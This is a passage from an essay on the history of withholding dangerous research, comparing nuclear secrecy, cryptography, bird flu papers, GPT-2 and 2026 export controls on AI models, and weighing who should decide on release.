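| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | The advisory board, NSABB | Two journals and the Dutch government | Control of journals, and an export licence | Papers ready to print | Officials gave up on controlled access and the board changed its advice |
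| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Control of the model | The quality of the model's text | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Quantum circuits, 2026 | Google's team | Google | Control of its own paper | A cheaper attack on encryption | A French researcher published similar circuits |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Control of servers, then export law | The models' hacking skill, then a reported way round the safeguards | Commerce reviewed its concerns and lifted the controls |

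Someone could usually withhold the result, but timely release was less common. In just three of the eight episodes, the people in charge released the material because they thought the reason for withholding it no longer applied: the *Physical Review* after the war, OpenAI in 2019 and the Commerce Department in June 2026. In the others, a rival published, businesses lobbied, or officials couldn't build the system they had planned.

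### From discoverers to officials

Seven years after Szilard's circle asked physicists in Paris not to publish, Congress wrote atomic secrecy into criminal law. The magazine Science for the People quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's judgement that the physicists' self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly" into government control of publication. Discoverers who want rivals to hold back can't force them to, so they need help from a body that can. Once that body is involved, it no longer needs the discoverers' consent. Anthropic argued for caution about its own models, and the caution that followed went further than the company wanted.

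But sometimes the discoverers want to publish and others raise the alarm, as the NSA did in cryptography and the advisory board did in the bird flu dispute. Discoverers also sometimes keep control of the decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and the Californian doctors did when they withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin. No official tried to overrule them. The government seems to take over mainly when an agency already regards the subject as its own, as the NSA did with codes.

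The historian Michael Falcone, writing in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, offers another exception. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of a new technique for combining DNA from different organisms. As in 1939, a few scientists had called for a voluntary halt and others had objected fiercely. This time, Falcone writes, the state largely stayed out, and the meeting produced a narrow set of voluntary guidelines. That understates the government's role, since NIH required its grant holders to follow safety rules from 1976, but no agency took over deciding what biologists could publish.

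### After the result exists

In every case in the table except atomic energy from 1946, the decision came after the result existed and some outsiders knew of it. By then the only choices left were how much detail to release, to whom and when. Deciding earlier is hard because a reviewer has to guess what the research will produce. The NSA's experts, for example, approved the grant that led to RSA without foreseeing the result.

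Some rules apply earlier. The Atomic Energy Act covers ideas that nobody has had yet, and the American biology policy of 2026 denies funding to some experiments before they start. Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, explains that research on a new method of enriching uranium stays open until the method shows "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material", when it becomes restricted data. A government classifier said such a technology becomes secret when it reaches "adolescence".

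This rule made the tightening argument official and set a point at which openness stops. The Department of Energy had a practical reason for the rule, since the department relied on universities and companies to invent the next generation of equipment. Galison objects that by the time a method works, the journal articles are in print and the graduate students who understand it have moved on. He is right about the science, but the engineering that makes a method practical comes later, and the rule may still protect that.

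### Old laws for new problems

When officials want to restrict something new, they tend to start with a law they already have. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets under the Espionage Act of 1917, which Congress wrote to protect things like dockyards, codebooks and troop movements. Galison (2010), in *Secrecy in Three Acts*, shows that the Atomic Energy Act took much of its wording and its scale of punishments from the Espionage Act. The new law went further and threatened private scientists with jail.

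Courts can also interpret old laws very broadly. In 1917 a federal judge in California applied the Espionage Act to a film about the American Revolution that showed British soldiers committing atrocities. He accepted that such atrocities had happened, but thought it was the wrong time to turn Americans against an ally. The authorities seized the film and jailed its producer, Robert Goldstein.

Export law has been the preferred tool since the 1970s. *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022) discusses a history of American export controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige. The controls began as temporary measures in the First World War, returned in the Second and stayed for the Cold War. Congress had to keep renewing them until 2018, when it made them permanent. Wellerstein, one of the reviewers, calls them "the largest state apparatus of formal censorship in the United States".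 Unlike classification, they apply to unclassified knowledge and to people who have no security clearance or government grant, which made them useful against cryptographers and later against Anthropic.

A Harvard researcher, replying to Daniels and Krige in Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy*, points out that officials need at least two years to get other countries to adopt the same export controls. By contrast, in 2026 an open-weight model nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on one test after four months.

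When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it relied on export law, although President Trump had ordered a purpose-built process for releasing AI models ten days earlier. Agencies hadn't designed that process yet, but it was also going to be voluntary, whereas export law could compel the company. The case therefore doesn't quite fit the usual explanation, that officials borrow an old law because nothing better exists yet. The physicists of 1940 are a different kind of exception, since Breit's scheme used no law at all. The team that studied AI-designed toxins set up its own access committee before publishing.

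### Danger, state interests or self-protection

Scholars disagree about what drives these controls. Danger is the simplest explanation, but it fits cryptography worst. If danger were the whole explanation, restrictions would tighten as a technology became more harmful, yet the government relaxed its controls on cryptography while encryption was getting stronger and spreading. The danger explanation matches the idea behind restricted data in nuclear research. D'Agostino (2021), writing about Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes that idea as the belief that the bomb is so singular a threat to humanity that keeping it secret requires a special legal category.

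Others emphasize state interests, especially in wartime. Galison sees American secrecy as a ratchet turned by war. In his account, the laws of 1917, 1946 and 2001 extended it from troop positions to a whole field of physics, and then to much of government and civil life. Replying to their reviewers in Epstein and colleagues, Daniels and Krige say that governments control what has "perceived strategic value". Strategic value explains some controls that danger can't. For example, when President Reagan offered in 1986 to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment.

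State interests also explain why the letter to Anthropic sorted customers by nationality, regardless of how they used the models. A Yale researcher had already argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* that export controls in general restrict users when they should restrict harmful uses. But state interests explain little about why OpenAI held back GPT-2, since no government had asked it to.

Institutions may also keep secrets to protect themselves. In Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein lists the changing reasons for nuclear secrecy, including keeping Congress from learning about the Manhattan Project and shutting it down. He argues that secrecy comes from human decisions, not the weapons themselves, and that institutions then help it persist. Falcone adds that agencies often acted out of weakness, because they feared a court might use the government's own laws to dismantle the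 system.

According to Galison, Arvin Quist, who studied classification for the Department of Energy, found that it had no agreed principles. Quist looked for some in trade secret law and held up the recipe for Coca-Cola as a model of a well-kept secret.

The 1939 case is the hardest to explain as self-protection, because Szilard had no job, let alone an agency to defend. Wellerstein himself is wary of this cynical explanation. In the archives, he more often found officials struggling with the same doubts as their critics.

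The timing of release helps tell these explanations apart. If danger drives control, we would expect officials to release a secret once other countries have it. If state interests drive control, officials would release it when trade or diplomacy makes sharing worthwhile. If institutions are protecting themselves, they would keep it until outsiders force them to release it. This evidence best fits state interests, though outside pressure often made officials notice those interests. Governments released reactor data when companies wanted to build reactors, and loosened controls on encryption when companies wanted to sell software. Galison thinks historians, activists and scientists would have achieved very little in the declassification of the 1990s if industry hadn't also been demanding it.

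Danger still explains part of the pattern. Weapon designs stayed secret long after reactor data was released, and officials seldom try to restrict research that nobody worries about. Danger seems to determine which subjects get attention, but not how long the restrictions last.

Internal records would be a better test, because they can show what officials feared. The Atomic Energy Commission's papers on its radiation experiments are strong evidence that it was protecting itself. Nobody outside the government has comparable papers for the Anthropic letter. Until such papers become public, outsiders can't tell how much officials worried about hacking, foreign spies or Anthropic's independence.

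### Who should decide

Each possible decider has a serious weakness.

| Decider | Knowledge of the risk | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverers | Know the result best, but often not the attackers | Want credit, funding or profit | Mostly to colleagues | Only as far as others agree |
| Journals | Depends on their reviewers | Want important papers | To readers and publishers | Wide, but authors can publish elsewhere |
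| Expert boards | Good if members understand both the science and the threat | Members may do similar research | To whoever appoints them | Usually one country |
| Companies | Know their own systems best | Sell the product | To owners, customers and regulators | Wherever they operate, but not over rivals |
| States | Have secret intelligence, but may lack the science | Want an advantage over other states | To voters and legislatures, if these can see the evidence | Their own territory, plus export rules |
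| Courts | Learn it from the parties | Usually the least | Through published reasons and appeals | Usually one country |

Discoverers give up the most by staying silent, and money could help compensate them. There is a precedent of sorts. When the government took over atomic patents, a board compensated the inventors. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues received $300,000 in 1953 for their work on slow neutrons, according to Galison. Szilard's proposed fund for silent physicists would have served a similar purpose. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure. AI labs would store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which could later establish who found something first, as the dates on manuscripts were supposed to in 1939.

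Expert boards can usually only advise. Wasil and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published even if the NSABB had advised against it. It also matters who runs the board. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish between who takes part in a release decision and who manages and funds the process. In the bird flu dispute, a board independent of NIH would have been easier to trust, even if it had reached the same answer.

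AI companies make most decisions about their own models but are often vague about who inside the company makes them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The policies were unclear about who had the final decision or a veto, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Several companies measured risk by comparison with their competitors, so standards across the industry could fall together.

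These scores reflect what companies put in writing, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy. The law may also encourage vague policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company can lower its risk of fines by promising less. The outside auditors that some companies have agreed to hire may help if they can see who overruled whom.

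A state can compel a company, but it has interests of its own. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that because the NSA's criteria for covered frontier models are secret, developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies, and the public can't comment on the criteria. It adds that foreign developers may have trouble at home if they give a model to an American intelligence agency. The NSA understands hacking, but it also does a lot of hacking itself, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds software flaws.

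Courts have the least stake in the result, but they often hear about a dispute too late to settle it, as in the *Progressive* case.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers, with stricter conditions of access for the more capable and autonomous ones. It would give the main role to independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation publishing common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. Developers could assign the tiers quickly themselves, but nobody independent would check the results. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which would carry authority but be slow and crude.

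The comparison with the internet is too hopeful. A company that ignores internet protocols can't connect to anybody, but a developer that ignores access tiers and releases its model's parameters may gain users. Independent evaluators would therefore need a government to enforce their decisions, and agreements between governments to reach developers abroad.

Even so, evaluators who neither sell the model nor want to spy with it are better placed to judge the danger, and a public authority is better placed to give orders, so it makes sense to split the work between them. The authority's orders should expire unless it justifies them again. Congress left such a rule out of the atomic energy law, but the NSA's response to the 1979 deadline for patent secrecy orders suggests that one can work.

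Even with rules like these, someone would still have to decide where the limit lies, and almost everyone in these disputes has trusted their own judgement on that. Wellerstein recalls in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that even activists who campaigned against nuclear secrecy often accepted the need for some secrets, but believed that "only they had the wisdom to decide where the line was".

### Limits of the comparison

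Eight episodes are too few to establish a general pattern, and they aren't independent. The bird flu board compared itself with the nuclear physicists, and officials in three fields used export rules. In an interview, Galison and Cohen discuss how the Manhattan Project's model of secrecy soon dominated many other areas. If later officials were copying earlier ones, the similarities between episodes are weaker evidence of what dangerous research requires.

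The cases are also mostly American. Falcone, following Wellerstein, writes that the United States has struggled over secrecy more than any other nuclear power, while France accepted it much more easily. In the Soviet Union, according to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, bomb scientists and engineers were the grassroots of the secrecy system. A history based on Soviet or French cases might include few discoverers who lost an argument with officials, because fewer discoverers would have argued with them.

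A list of public disputes makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because successfully kept secrets don't produce disputes. Outsiders know about GCHQ's work on public-key encryption only because GCHQ eventually released it. Galison estimated in 2004 that the classified literature was five to ten times as large as the open literature in libraries, though that figure is very rough and much of the material presumably has nothing to do with research.

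Dangerous results that were published without anyone noticing the danger are also missing from the record, because nobody disputed their publication. This makes openness look safer than it is. The 1940 letter about the first step towards plutonium stands out only because Louis Turner had worked out the importance of that step a few weeks earlier.

Official figures on licence refusals can also be misleading. Daniels and Krige (in Epstein and colleagues) cite two legal scholars who observed in 1967 that exporters didn't apply for a licence unless they were fairly sure of getting one. A low refusal rate could therefore mean either that the controls were mild or that they deterred people from applying. Daniels and Krige accept that nobody can be certain how well export controls worked, because that depends on what would have happened without them.
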